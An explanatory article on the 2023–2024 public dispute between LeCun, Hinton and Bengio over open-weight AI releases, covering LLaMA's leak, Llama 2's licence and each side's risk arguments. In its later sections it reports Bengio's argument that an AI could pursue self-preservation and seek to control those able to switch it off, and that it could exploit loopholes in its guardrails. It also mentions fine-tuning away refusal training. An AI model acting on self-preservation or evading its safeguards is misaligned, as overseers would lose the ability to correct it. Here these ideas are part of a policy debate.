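# LeCun, Hinton and Bengio on open-source AI: the public dispute of 2023 and 2024

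## The three scientists and what "open-source AI" meant

In 2023 and 2024 the computer scientists Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio argued in public over whether companies should let anyone download their most powerful artificial intelligence models. LeCun, who worked for Meta, the owner of Facebook, defended open release. Hinton and Bengio thought it would become dangerous as the models improved. The three had shared the 2018 Turing Award, often described as the Nobel Prize of computing, for their work on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI systems. They had reportedly been friends for more than thirty years, and Fortune noted in May 2023 that the press had called them the "godfathers" of AI since the award.

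### Three colleagues

The Association for Computing Machinery, the field's main professional society, announced the award on 27 March 2019. ACM (2019) credited the three with breakthroughs that had made deep neural networks "a critical component of computing". A neural network is a program made of layers of simple computing units with adjustable connections between them. The idea had been out of fashion for years, and by the early 2000s the three were among the few researchers still committed to it, according to *Yoshua Bengio is awarded the 'the Nobel Prize of computing'*, an announcement by Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded.

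Hinton taught at the University of Toronto, where he supervised LeCun's postdoctoral work. At the time of the award he was also a vice-president at Google. He left in May 2023, saying he wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI.

LeCun took his doctorate in Paris in 1987 and joined AT&T's Bell Labs in 1988. There he worked on convolutional networks, a method of image recognition that later became standard in driving assistance and medical imaging. LeCun (2023), in *Testimony of Yann LeCun*, a statement to the US Senate's intelligence committee, gives his two posts that year as professor at New York University and chief AI scientist at Meta. He had come to the company in 2013 to set up its research laboratory, FAIR. According to Goldman (2024), in *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama*, his first question when Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, discussed the job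 with him was whether the laboratory would open-source its work. So his attachment to openness was a good ten years older than the quarrel. (He has since left Meta for a start-up of his own, as The Decoder reported.)

Bengio worked alongside LeCun at Bell Labs in the early 1990s, then made his career at the Université de Montréal. His 2000 paper *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* represented word meanings as long lists of numbers, an idea that every modern chatbot relies on. He had advised Microsoft, but in 2023 he was still primarily a university professor. All three scientists took part in a Canadian research programme on learning in machines and brains.

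### What a person can do with the weights

The dispute was over a file of numbers called weights. Each weight is the strength of one connection in a neural network, and changing the weights changes what the network computes. Training adjusts them repeatedly until they capture the patterns in a body of data. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is trained on an enormous quantity of text to predict the next word. When training ends, nearly everything the model has learned is in its weights.

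Producing a model's weights costs far more than using them. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) reports that training a model with 65 billion weights took Meta about 21 days on 2,048 specialised processors, or roughly a million processor-hours. A smaller model in the same family, with 13 billion weights, ran on a single processor and still outperformed GPT-3, an OpenAI model more than ten times its size, on most tests. At two bytes per weight, the smaller model takes up about 26 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop's disk. Anyone who receives the weights avoids the usual cost of such training, which a New York Times report carried by the NZ Herald in May 2023 put at tens of millions of dollars.

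Most companies keep the file to themselves. Users can reach a closed model only through its developer's service, which runs the model on the company's computers. The journalist Billy Perrigo described these services as online interfaces that let people interact with a model without meaningfully changing its inner workings. The company can log requests, filter answers, suspend an account or withdraw the model.

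An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, so its developer has none of those controls. People can run the model on a private machine where nobody else sees their requests. Researchers can study its internals to learn how it arrives at its answers. Anyone with a copy can share it, and the copies keep working even if the developer later regrets the release.

The holder of the weights can also change the model. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small dataset to alter its behaviour, and it needs a tiny fraction of the original computing power. A law firm might fine-tune a general model on contracts. Developers use the same process to train a model to refuse harmful requests, and somebody with the weights can use it to undo that training. Some companies sell fine-tuning of their closed models, but they run it on their own machines, where they can inspect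 the data or decline the job.

In the spring of 2023, researchers at Stanford University built a chatbot on top of Meta's weights and put it online. One of them soon got it to give instructions for disposing of a dead body and to produce racist text, and the team took the chatbot down. They could do that because it was a service, but nobody could withdraw the underlying weights, which by then were circulating on the internet.

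### LLaMA, GPT-4 and Llama 2

Those weights belonged to LLaMA, and Meta had not meant to give them to everyone. The company was nervous about releases after Galactica, a model trained on scientific texts that it published in November 2022 and withdrew after three days of ridicule and anger over invented citations and offensive answers. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two weeks later, to huge success, and Meta was now behind. LeCun argued for publishing the language model that the company's researchers had ready, but the legal and policy teams resisted. The New York Times (2023) reported that Jennifer Newstead, Meta's chief legal officer, warned Zuckerberg that an open approach could attract regulators already scrutinizing the company.

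Meta's release of LLaMA on 24 February 2023 was a compromise. *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) offered the model in four sizes under a licence for non-commercial research, and Meta decided case by case which academics, public bodies and industry laboratories would get it. When someone asked why the model was not open, LeCun replied on X that the last time Meta had made a language model available to everyone, people "threw vitriol at our face".

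The restriction lasted about a week. On 3 March, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*, somebody posted the whole package for download on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Meta sent takedown requests to sites that hosted it, without much effect. VentureBeat pointed out that this leak, not Meta's own release, first gave developers around the world full access to a language model of that quality. In June two US senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, wrote to Zuckerberg to complain that the release invited fraud, malware and harassment.

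In the same month as the leak, OpenAI launched GPT-4, then the strongest language model available, without releasing its weights. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) also omits details of the model's size, training data and computing power, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. OpenAI had published models openly in its early years. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, now called that policy "wrong", according to Fortune (2023).

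Meta therefore had to decide how to release LLaMA's successor after the leak and the senators' letter, and with a closed rival well ahead. Its leaders debated this in weekly calls. LeCun and Joelle Pineau, the head of FAIR, wanted a full release because they thought outside developers would improve the model faster and more cheaply than Meta could alone. Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, agreed with them, according to an account LeCun later gave on stage and French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reported. Other executives asked how the company would charge for something it had given away, and what would happen legally if a criminal used the model for hacking. The leak had also weakened the case for caution in one respect, because many researchers and businesses had written to Meta asking for an open version that they could lawfully build on.

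Zuckerberg canvassed everyone and then decided. LeCun remembers him saying, "Okay, we're just going to do it." That quote, and the account that Meta's scientists won over their chief executive, come mostly from LeCun, who had an interest in the story. But Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, confirms that Zuckerberg heard from people who were for, against and in between.

Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, announcing it as "open source" and free for research and commercial use (Meta, 2023). *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) explained that Meta had also trained a fourth size, with 34 billion weights, but was delaying its release because there had not been time to red-team it sufficiently, that is, to have testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. Meta released each of the other sizes in two versions, a chat model fine-tuned to be helpful and refuse dangerous requests,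 and the base model without that fine-tuning, which came with advice to take particular care. Users could therefore get Llama 2 without the chat model's safeguards by choosing the base model.

| Model | Date (2023) | Size, in billions of weights | Access to the weights | MMLU score of the largest version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 24 February | 7, 13, 33 and 65 | Approved researchers; in practice anyone after 3 March | 63.4% |
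| GPT-4 | March | Undisclosed | None | 86.4% |
| Llama 2 | 18 July | 7, 13 and 70 | Anyone who accepted the licence | 68.9% |

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 school, university and professional subjects. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, scored 70% on it, and Llama 2 roughly matched that. Llama 2 was much further behind in programming, solving about 30% of the problems in a standard set, against 67% for GPT-4. The first openly licensed model from a large American company in this race was a good deal weaker than the best closed one, which affected what people on each side were prepared to say about it.

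### Open-weight and open-source

Programmers had used the phrase "open source" in a stricter sense for decades before anyone applied it to Llama 2. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, requires that a licence not discriminate against any person, group or field of activity, so anyone may use the software for any purpose.

Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* required any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users at the time of the release to get separate permission, which Meta could refuse. This covered a handful of very large rivals, including Snapchat, which had 750 million users according to Fortune (2023). No licensee could use the model or its output to improve a competing language model. An attached policy banned many uses, including malware, weapons and the operation of critical infrastructure. Meta could end the licence of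 anyone who broke the terms and require them to delete their copy.

The Open Source Initiative's *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source* objected to the limits on both users and uses, and asked Meta to stop using the term. Meta also did not publish the model's training data. Software is open when people have its source code and can rebuild it, and the nearest equivalent for a language model would include the training data or at least a full account of them. Touvron and colleagues disclosed only that they had used two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of publicly available text, none of it from Meta's own products. Goldman's article says the data included Facebook and Instagram posts, but Touvron and colleagues are the better authority on this because they trained the model.

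Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, compared the critics to people who insist that only vinyl is good music, and said that hardly any capable model would pass their test. He had a point about how few models would pass, but that didn't make the critics' definition wrong. By late 2024 Google and Microsoft had switched to the term "open weights", the more accurate name for what Meta was doing.

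LeCun, Hinton and Bengio mostly kept saying "open source", and little in their disagreement depends on the licence. Licence conditions constrain businesses with lawyers much more than a criminal who has the file on a private computer. David Evan Harris, a former manager of responsible AI research at Meta, told GZERO Media in *Why Meta opened up* that "the threat of lawsuit is the enforcement". For someone worried about misuse, then, a model under Llama 2's licence poses almost the same problem as one under a completely free licence, because the weights of both are publicly available.

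### The question in dispute

Few people in the dispute wanted every model open or every model closed. LeCun told the senators in September 2023 that openness did not mean "every model can or should be open sourced", and that proprietary models had their place. Clegg defended the release of Llama 2 partly by telling the BBC that the models Meta was publishing were "quite stupid". The Decoder reported that summer that Zuckerberg also pointed to the limits of existing systems, and accepted that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would require the company to reconsider. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and a major funder of AI safety work, was on the more worried side, but said that he had nothing against open language models as such. He objected to the plan to "keep releasing ever more powerful versions".

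In January 2024 Zuckerberg announced that Meta planned to build general intelligence, AI with human-level ability in all fields, and to "open source it responsibly". He expected the company to have 350,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips by the end of the year, compared with the 2,048 processors used to train the largest LLaMA. LeCun disagreed with Hinton and Bengio about whether developers should keep publishing the weights as models became more capable and, if they should stop at some point, how anyone would recognise that point before passing it.

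## What they said to each other in public

The public disagreement began over training new models and later extended to releasing weights. In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Developers should build powerful AI systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive", according to a passage quoted in The Logic. Bengio signed, as did Elon Musk and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the field's standard textbook. Hinton, who was still at Google, did not sign, and LeCun openly opposed the letter.

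### From the pause letter to the extinction statement

Bengio gave his reasons on his website. In a passage that the news site DailyAI quotes, he wrote that the systems he wanted to slow down could already "trick a human being into believing it is conversing with a peer". He added that nobody, including the people who built them, could be certain that such tools would never serve a catastrophic purpose.

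LeCun thought this was a panic. On 2 April he posted on Twitter that people were "hyperventilating about AI risk" because of a single myth, the "preposterously stupid" idea that a superintelligent system would doom humanity the minute somebody turned it on. A few days later he discussed the letter in an online video with Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who had co-founded the Google Brain research team. LeCun called delaying research "a new wave of obscurantism", meaning a wish to keep knowledge from spreading, and compared it with the Catholic Church's resistance to the printing press. He thought few of the signatories really expected AI to eliminate humanity at short notice, and he agreed with those who worried about false or toxic output. He also said that governments should regulate products but leave research and development alone, a position he held all year.

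LeCun seems at first to have underestimated how alarmed his two friends were. In a Facebook discussion with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, he wrote that neither Bengio nor Hinton saw any significant probability of AI killing everyone. Aaronson pointed out that Bengio had signed the letter, and that Hinton had recently called such an outcome "not inconceivable".

When Hinton left Google in May, he agreed that AI "could figure out how to kill humans" and said "it's not clear to me that we can solve this problem", according to jai, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum. He also said he regretted his work because of how people might misuse AI, and consoled himself with the usual excuse: "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." Later that month Bengio published *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, an essay about autonomous systems that might do catastrophic harm to a large part of humanity.

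On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The journalist Garrison Lovely notes that Hinton and Bengio were the first two signatories listed, followed by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the heads of other leading laboratories. LeCun did not sign. The list became important in the autumn, when LeCun accused executives named directly below Hinton and Bengio of lobbying for their own benefit.

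In June Fortune reported that Bengio felt "lost" and that Hinton was warning of a "nightmare scenario", while LeCun told journalists in Paris that he expected no doomsday. Bengio and LeCun also took opposite sides that month in the Munk Debate in Toronto on whether AI threatened human existence. None of this was about open models yet, although Meta released Llama 2 a few weeks later.

### The Facebook thread and the policy paper

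In October, LeCun linked extinction risk to open source in an appeal on Facebook and X to the "heretofore silent majority of AI scientists and engineers". He did not say how many people he thought this majority included. He wanted to hear from people who "do not believe in AI extinction scenarios", or who believed that humans could make AI powerful and safe, and who thought that "the best way to do so is through open source AI platforms". He wrote in capitals that they needed to speak up. On the most natural reading, this majority excluded a researcher who thought extinction far-fetched but wanted the strongest models kept closed. The quotations come from a collection of his posts on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data.

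The Facebook version drew more than 150 comments over a weekend, probably 14 and 15 October, including one from Bengio. VentureBeat paraphrased his reply to LeCun rather than quoting it. Bengio said that nobody yet knew how to design AI that was both powerful and safe, and that the world needed to invest heavily in safety research and governance. He then questioned whether it was wise to open-source powerful systems, and compared it to handing out dangerous weapons freely.

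LeCun answered each point, saying that engineers should design systems to be safe instead of imagining catastrophes, that a lot of money was already going into making AI reliable, and that the comparison with weapons was wrong because AI was meant to enhance human intelligence. Jason Eisner, a professor at Johns Hopkins University who also directed research at a Microsoft laboratory, sided with Bengio on the weapons comparison. Bengio agreed and added that although nobody could reduce the risk to zero, restricting access to powerful systems would limit the harm.

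In this thread, Bengio challenged LeCun directly on open weights, making the same objection that Hinton would make more rudely two weeks later. Bengio limited his objection to *powerful* systems. LeCun replied with an argument about what AI is for, which would apply equally to weak and strong models.

The following week Hinton and Bengio published a policy paper with 22 other academics and experts, including the leading Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, the Nobel-winning psychologist Daniel Kahneman and Yuval Noah Harari, the author of *Sapiens*. The group warned of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems", a phrase Lovely quotes, and wrote that no one knew how to reliably align AI behaviour with complex values. They wanted companies and governments to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety, VentureBeat reported. Promoting the paper, Hinton said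 that companies planned to train models with a hundred times more computation within 18 months, and that "no one knows how powerful they will be".

Bengio wrote a column in Canada's Globe and Mail at about the same time. He said the risks were "keeping me up at night", particularly when he thought about his grandson.

### The exchange on X, 29 October to 1 November

The argument took place as governments were about to act on AI. President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, and Britain held an international AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November, so everyone involved had an audience of officials as well as followers.

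Max Tegmark opened the exchange on Sunday 29 October. He is a physicist at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter. "Yann, I'd love to hear you make arguments rather than acronyms," he wrote to LeCun. He thanked Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, for recognising that the case for existential risk "can't be refuted with snark and corporate lobbying alone". Tegmark attributed that case to people including Alan Turing, Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

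Tegmark had brought up corporate lobbying, evidently with Meta in mind. LeCun replied the same day with the same charge against Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, three names from the end of Tegmark's list. He wrote that they were "the ones doing massive corporate lobbying at the moment" and were "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry", that is, to bend the rules to suit their own companies. He then wrote that the scientists, Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio, were "giving ammunition" to people who lobbied for a ban on open research and development.

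The line that newspapers quoted most came immediately after it. If "your fearmongering campaigns" succeeded, LeCun wrote, they would inevitably end in what he and Tegmark would both consider a catastrophe, in which "a small number of companies will control AI". Several reports presented this as an attack on the executives. Business Insider's *The 'stakes are too high' to ignore extinction risks of AI* (2023), for instance, has LeCun accusing prominent founders of fear-mongering in order to control the technology. But he was writing to Tegmark, and the sentence before was about Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio, so "your" most naturally means them. LeCun accused the executives of lobbying, and the scientists of spreading fear that the lobbyists could use. (The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* lists Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI among the accused in place of Amodei. The post,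 which DailyAI embeds, has Amodei.)

LeCun answered the request for arguments in a long post. He said he had already made plenty of them to show that the scenarios Tegmark feared were "preposterous". He wrote that AI was not "some natural phenomenon beyond our control" (quoted in Tangermann, *Godfather of AI Warns That Powerful Companies Are Seizing Control of It*), because identifiable people were building it and could choose to build it well. He argued that anyone who demanded regulation of research was implying that those people were incompetent, reckless, self-destructive or evil. He also claimed that most academics supported open research, with Hinton, Bengio and Russell the notable exceptions.

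LeCun feared that regulation would abolish open-source AI. A few companies on the American West Coast and in China would then control the systems that everybody got information from, "and hence control people's entire digital diet". He wrote that this "is what keeps me up at night". Bengio had used nearly the same words about the technology itself in his column a few days earlier.

**Ng's accusation.** On 30 October the Australian Financial Review published an interview with Ng, LeCun's partner in the April video. Ng said that certain large technology companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" because they would rather not compete with open source. He said lobbyists were using this fear to argue for laws that would damage the open-source community. He did not accuse Hinton or Bengio. *Google Brain founder says big tech is lying about AI extinction danger* (2023), from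 the digest Best of AI, reports that he thought AI needed regulation but disliked the direction governments were taking.

The headline said that big technology companies were "lying", and LeCun enjoyed it. On 31 October he posted, with a smiling face, that at least one large company, meaning Meta, was open-sourcing its models "and not lying about AI existential risk". But he also wrote, in a comment that VentureBeat reproduces, "Lying is a big word that I haven't used." That was a bit disingenuous after the joke, but he went on to state his complaint more carefully. He wrote that some of the leaders were "genuinely worried about existential risk" but wrong, and that a superiority complex led them to think they could be trusted with the technology and the public could not. In another post from this period he said he knew that Hassabis, at least, was sincere.

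Hassabis denied the charge on 31 October. "I pretty much disagree with most of those comments from Yann," he told CNBC, in an interview carried by NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over 'fearmongering' claim*. He said his company was not seeking regulatory capture and that he wanted people to discuss very powerful systems well before they existed. He also raised concerns about access to AI systems, since people could use a general technology for harm.

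Hinton joined the argument the same day with a post about Ng. He wrote that Ng was claiming the idea of extinction by AI was a "big-tech conspiracy", and that one datapoint did not fit: "I left Google so that I could speak freely about the existential threat." His resignation is good evidence that he meant what he said, since he gave up a position at one of the companies that would supposedly profit from the fear. It has no bearing on whether other people repeated the warning for commercial reasons.

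LeCun replied directly to Hinton and granted that he was sincere. "You and Yoshua are inadvertently helping" people who wanted to put AI research "under lock and key", he wrote, and protect their businesses by banning open research, open-source code and open-access models. This was milder than Sunday's talk of fearmongering campaigns. It was also the clearest statement of his objection to his two old colleagues, which was that they were honest people producing an effect they would not want.

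**Nuclear weapons.** Around the same time LeCun had asked his followers a question. Since many stories of AI doom sounded like science fiction, could Skynet, the computer system that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, have taken over "if SkyNet had been open source?" Hinton replied on 31 October: "Let's open source nuclear weapons too to make them safer." The good guys would always have bigger ones than the bad guys, he went on, "so it should all be OK". (He repeated the comparison on another occasion, when he likened open-sourcing big models to selling nuclear weapons at Radio Shack, as Balakrishnan and McIntyre, in *AI can't be slowed down, Hinton says*, reported.)

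Benzinga's *'Let's Open Source Nuclear Weapons Too'* quotes LeCun's reply: "AI is designed to make humanity smarter, not wipe out entire cities." He did not see the analogy's relevance. He was tired of it by then, and had drawn a similar contrast between bombs and AI earlier in October. Hinton was mocking the inference that a dangerous thing becomes safer once everybody has it, and LeCun had replied that AI was not designed to be dangerous. Neither addressed the other's point on X that day.

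**Products and research.** On 1 November LeCun said what regulation he would accept. "Regulating product deployment is fine," he wrote, and it was necessary for systems on which lives depend, such as driving assistance. He opposed "regulating AI research and development", particularly through "arbitrary limits on computation levels". Biden's order, issued two days earlier, required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. The order did not limit how much computation they could use, but LeCun thought that any such threshold would soon look foolish. He compared it with an old American export control on fast computers that had ended up covering the PlayStation 2.

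A downloadable model doesn't clearly fit into this scheme. A university can use the same file for research that a business builds into a product, and Llama 2's licence allowed both. In April LeCun had told Ng that whatever OpenAI was then releasing was product development, not research. He treated open models differently, writing in another post that October that he was "very much against regulations that would make open source AI illegal or difficult". Hinton and Bengio were worried about the release itself, so a rule that applied only once somebody built a product would have come too late to address their concern.

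LeCun also signed two open letters that autumn. One, from the Mozilla Foundation, argued that openness makes AI safer. The other asked Biden to protect open-source AI. Its signatories included prominent venture capitalists and executives of Meta, Hugging Face and the French start-up Mistral.

The tone was sometimes rougher than the quoted lines suggest. Someone posted a mock diagnosis of the "AI alarmists" that called Hinton an "ultra-leftist, world-class eccentric" and Bengio a "hopelessly naive idealist". LeCun shared it and admitted that he had giggled. But shortly before the exchange he had posted a photograph of the three of them, captioned "people can disagree about important things but still be good friends". The photograph got about 9,000 likes, more than four times as many as his appeal to the silent majority.

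### Bengio's reply, and whose opinion should count

Bengio's best-known response came in an interview with Business Insider on Thursday 2 November. He said that LeCun and others were claiming there was no problem, "but he doesn't know", and "nobody knows." He thought it dangerous to say such things "without any strong evidence that it can't happen". According to Bengio, LeCun accepted that AI might reach human-level ability in anything from a few years to a few decades, and Bengio said he completely agreed. The April video partly supports this account, because LeCun had told Ng there was "no question" that machines would equal or surpass people at some time in the next few decades. Bengio argued that with this much uncertainty and such high stakes, anyone who wanted to set the danger aside needed evidence.

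Bengio also accepted much of what LeCun feared, including that a handful of firms might come to control AI. Existential risk was one problem, he said, "but the concentration of power, in my opinion, is the number two problem", whereas LeCun ranked it first. Bengio said governments should listen to independent voices, and not only to technology companies, when they wrote rules.

LeCun kept posting through November. In a post preserved in a later collection on Hugging Face, he defined obscurantism as the belief that some knowledge is "too dangerous for people to have access to it". He noted that communist Romania had required a licence to own a typewriter. In April he had applied the word "obscurantism" to a pause in research, but now he used it against restrictions on access, which were closer to what Bengio had proposed on Facebook.

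Later in the month Hinton and LeCun clashed again on X, this time over expertise, just after OpenAI's board had dismissed Altman and then reinstated him. Hinton wrote that LeCun considered the risk of an AI takeover minuscule, and that this meant giving great weight to his own opinion and very little to the opinions of many equally qualified people. His point was that when well-informed people disagree widely about a danger, a person who puts it near zero has to be very sure that all the others are wrong.

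LeCun had claimed in October that "the *vast* majority of AI scientists and engineers" shared his view of the existential risk debate, which would put Hinton and Bengio in the minority. He had no poll to support this. Hinton's argument required only that enough competent people were worried, even if they were not a majority.

The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of deep learning, thought neither man had won the exchange. A year earlier, Hinton and LeCun had both been defending the field against him. In *Hinton vs LeCun vs Ng vs Tegmark vs O*, Marcus partly accepted Hinton's complaint, since LeCun did not strike him as a good listener. He thought LeCun had the stronger case in a separate argument over whether neural networks understand anything, where Hinton had only an intuition to offer. On regulation and risk, he thought LeCun had no plausible argument. He considered Tegmark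 the one clear winner, for what Tegmark had written that week about regulation. Tegmark had also been arguing with LeCun on X. Cédric O, a former French minister who now worked for Mistral, joined in, and LeCun defended O. The European Union was about to decide whether its AI Act would regulate models like Mistral's.

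## Whether future AI would threaten humanity

LeCun was confident about releasing weights because he expected machines as capable as people to arrive slowly and stay under human control. Bengio and Hinton thought such machines might arrive soon, and that nobody yet knew how to control them. Little of this disagreement was about the models already in use, which both LeCun and Bengio considered too weak to cause a catastrophe by themselves.

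### LeCun's reasons for calm

In interviews between June 2023 and March 2024, LeCun based his case on four premises:

- Language models cannot reason or plan beyond what their training covered, so human-level AI is a long way off.
- Intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate.
- People will set the goals of AI systems and build guardrails into them.
- Progress will be gradual, so engineers can correct dangerous behaviour while the systems are still weak.

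LeCun spent the most time on the limits of language models. In January 2024 he told TIME that they "can't really reason" and could not invent anything new. Two months later he explained the technical reasons in a long interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*).

LeCun argued that text contains too little information to teach a model most of what people know. A large model learns from about 10 trillion tokens, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes, which a person would need 170,000 years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimated that the optic nerve carries 20 megabytes per second, so the child has taken in more than 10¹⁵ bytes, over 50 times as much. He concluded that most human knowledge comes from observing and handling the world. His interviewer at TIME objected that a child's eyes take in mostly basic facts about objects and space, while text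 records the whole history of human thought. Counting bytes can't settle this, because an hour of raw video of a blank wall has far more bytes than a physics textbook but much less to learn from.

LeCun also argued that language models' errors accumulate. A model writes one token at a time, and each token has some chance *e* of taking the answer off course. If those chances are independent, an answer of *n* tokens stays on course with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, that probability is about 37% for a thousand tokens and less than one in 20,000 for ten thousand. LeCun acknowledged that independence was "a very strong assumption". The assumption fails if a model can notice a mistake and go back.

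LeCun also complained that a language model does the same amount of computation for every token, however hard the question, whereas people think longer about difficult problems. He expected human-level AI to take "at least a decade and probably much more".

On the wish to dominate, LeCun thought that people were confusing intelligence with ambition. Humans, baboons and wolves seek status because evolution shaped them for life in hierarchies. Orangutans are almost as clever as humans, he said, but they are solitary and have no such drive. A machine would have one only if somebody built it in, which would be stupid, and nobody would buy the product. (The TIME interviewer replied that this was why humans were the dominant species and orangutans were not.)

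LeCun's favourite comparison for gradual progress was the turbojet. Engineers refined jet engines for decades, without ever finding a general principle that made them safe, until people could cross oceans on two of them. He expected AI to improve in the same way, reaching the intelligence of a cat or a parrot first. He told The Hub (2023), a Canadian news site, that if a design turned out to be unsafe, people would not build it, just as they had given up on nuclear-powered cars. By December 2023 he put the risk of extinction by AI below that of an asteroid strike or a global nuclear war, according to CBS News' *Some experts push for transparency, open sourcing in AI development*.

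### Objective-driven AI

LeCun did not think that existing chatbots were safe in principle. He told The Hub that they were "intrinsically unsafe", and that if scaling them up could produce human-level intelligence, the result would be unsafe too. But he didn't believe that it could. He bet that within five years other systems would replace them, and he had a design in mind, which he called objective-driven AI. It works in this order:

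1. An encoder converts what the system observes, such as a question or a camera image, into an internal representation.
2. A world model, which has learned mainly by watching how things happen, predicts what would follow from each action the system might take.
3. A cost function gives every candidate plan a number, which is near zero if the plan achieves the task and higher if it falls short. Designers add further costs as guardrails, for instance for disobeying people or for hurting someone.
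4. The system adjusts the plan repeatedly to bring the total cost down, before it says or does anything.
5. A decoder turns the finished plan into words or movements.

Developers teach a chatbot to refuse harmful requests by giving it examples, and users then find odd prompts that the examples didn't cover. In LeCun's design, the guardrails are part of the calculation of every answer. He accepted that designers would sometimes get a guardrail wrong and have to correct it, but he thought it "ridiculous" to suppose that one slight error would kill everyone. He said, "I have a solution. So I'm not worried," but admitted in the same interview that nobody had built the design and so nobody knew whether it worked.

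### How a system might turn against people

Bengio's argument applies even to a machine that doesn't enjoy power. He told The Hub that for almost any goal, "a very useful subgoal is self-preservation", because a system achieves nothing once it is switched off. To protect itself, it may need to control its surroundings, including the people who could switch it off. AI safety researchers call such aims instrumental goals because a system pursues them as a means to something else. LeCun's point about orangutans concerns drives that evolution instils, and it doesn't rule out a drive that a system arrives at by planning.

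A person might also give an AI a dangerous goal directly. Bengio's 2023 *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* gave the example of Chaos-GPT, a program that someone had instructed, as a joke, to destroy humanity. It was far too weak to do so, but Bengio asked what would happen in five or ten years. He thought the danger required only that a few people with violent or misguided intentions get hold of a capable system. LeCun answered that better-behaved AI would stop them.

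In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), Bengio described how guardrails might fail in a system with a main goal, G, and a safety specification, S. Nobody can write down completely what is unacceptable, so S is only an approximation, probably in ordinary language. If the system can easily achieve G without violating any reasonable reading of S, there is no problem. If it can't, it will search for a way to achieve G while satisfying the letter of S, as a company's lawyers search for loopholes in tax law. LeCun's design seems just as exposed to this as a chatbot, and perhaps more so, because it searches for the plan with the lowest cost and would be rewarded for finding any loophole in its guardrails.

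Bengio agreed with LeCun that the models of 2023 lacked slow, deliberate reasoning, but disagreed about how long that would last. Before ChatGPT he had expected superhuman AI in 20 to 100 years, and by mid-2023 his 95% confidence interval was 5 to 20 years. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, could already plan better than people at that game, so the missing breakthrough was to combine that ability with the broad knowledge of GPT-4. Many laboratories were already trying to do this, while laws and treaties take years or decades to put in place.

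He also doubted that progress would stay gradual. Once a single AI system could do AI research as well as the best people, its owner could run hundreds of thousands of copies without a break, and they might take AI from human-level ability to far beyond it in months. He had little faith that people would choose not to build a dangerous machine. The physicists of the Manhattan Project went ahead with the first atomic test in 1945 despite some uncertainty about whether it would ignite the atmosphere.

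Hinton expected machines to overtake people partly because copies of a digital model can share what they learn. The copies have identical weights, so a thousand of them can each study different material and then share the resulting changes to their weights, which gives every copy what all of them have learned. People can't do this because no two brains have the same connections. They have to pass on knowledge in words, at a few bits per second by Bengio's estimate. This is how one model can absorb more text than anyone could read in thousands of lifetimes. But the chatbots of 2023 pooled knowledge this way only during training, not while talking to users. The argument also concerns only ability, and a system could have all that knowledge without having any goals.

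**Where the two sides part.** In his 2023 FAQ Bengio proposed a rough sum for the risk, which is useful for locating the disagreement. It uses four probabilities:

- *A*: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a price that a midsize company can afford.
- *B*: if so, somebody will deliberately tell it to do something catastrophic.
- *C*: if so, somebody will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, even without meaning to.
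- *D*: if *B* or *C* happens, existing defences will prevent the catastrophe.

The risk is then *A* × [1 − (1 − *B*)(1 − *C*)] × (1 − *D*). For example, someone who puts *A* at 50%, *B* and *C* at 20% each, and *D* at 90% gets a risk of 1.8%. LeCun did not dispute that bad people exist, but judging by his interviews, he would have put *A* very low, *C* close to zero and *D* close to one. Any one of those estimates alone would lower the total.

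Bengio thought precaution was the rational response to such uncertainty, even for someone who considered catastrophe unlikely. Critics compared this to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss justifies acting on even the smallest probability. Bengio replied that the probabilities were not tiny, since the median AI researcher in a December 2023 survey had put 5% on extinction-level harm. That figure is only an average of guesses, as he largely conceded, and he treated it as one signal among several. LeCun objected, more persuasively, that precaution has dangers too, above all the control of AI by a few companies.

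### The Munk Debate

Bengio and LeCun had argued all this in Toronto on 22 June 2023 at the Munk Debates, a Canadian series that polls its audience before and after each debate. The motion was that "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Tegmark, whose institute had organised the pause letter, argued for the motion with Bengio. LeCun opposed it with Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico.

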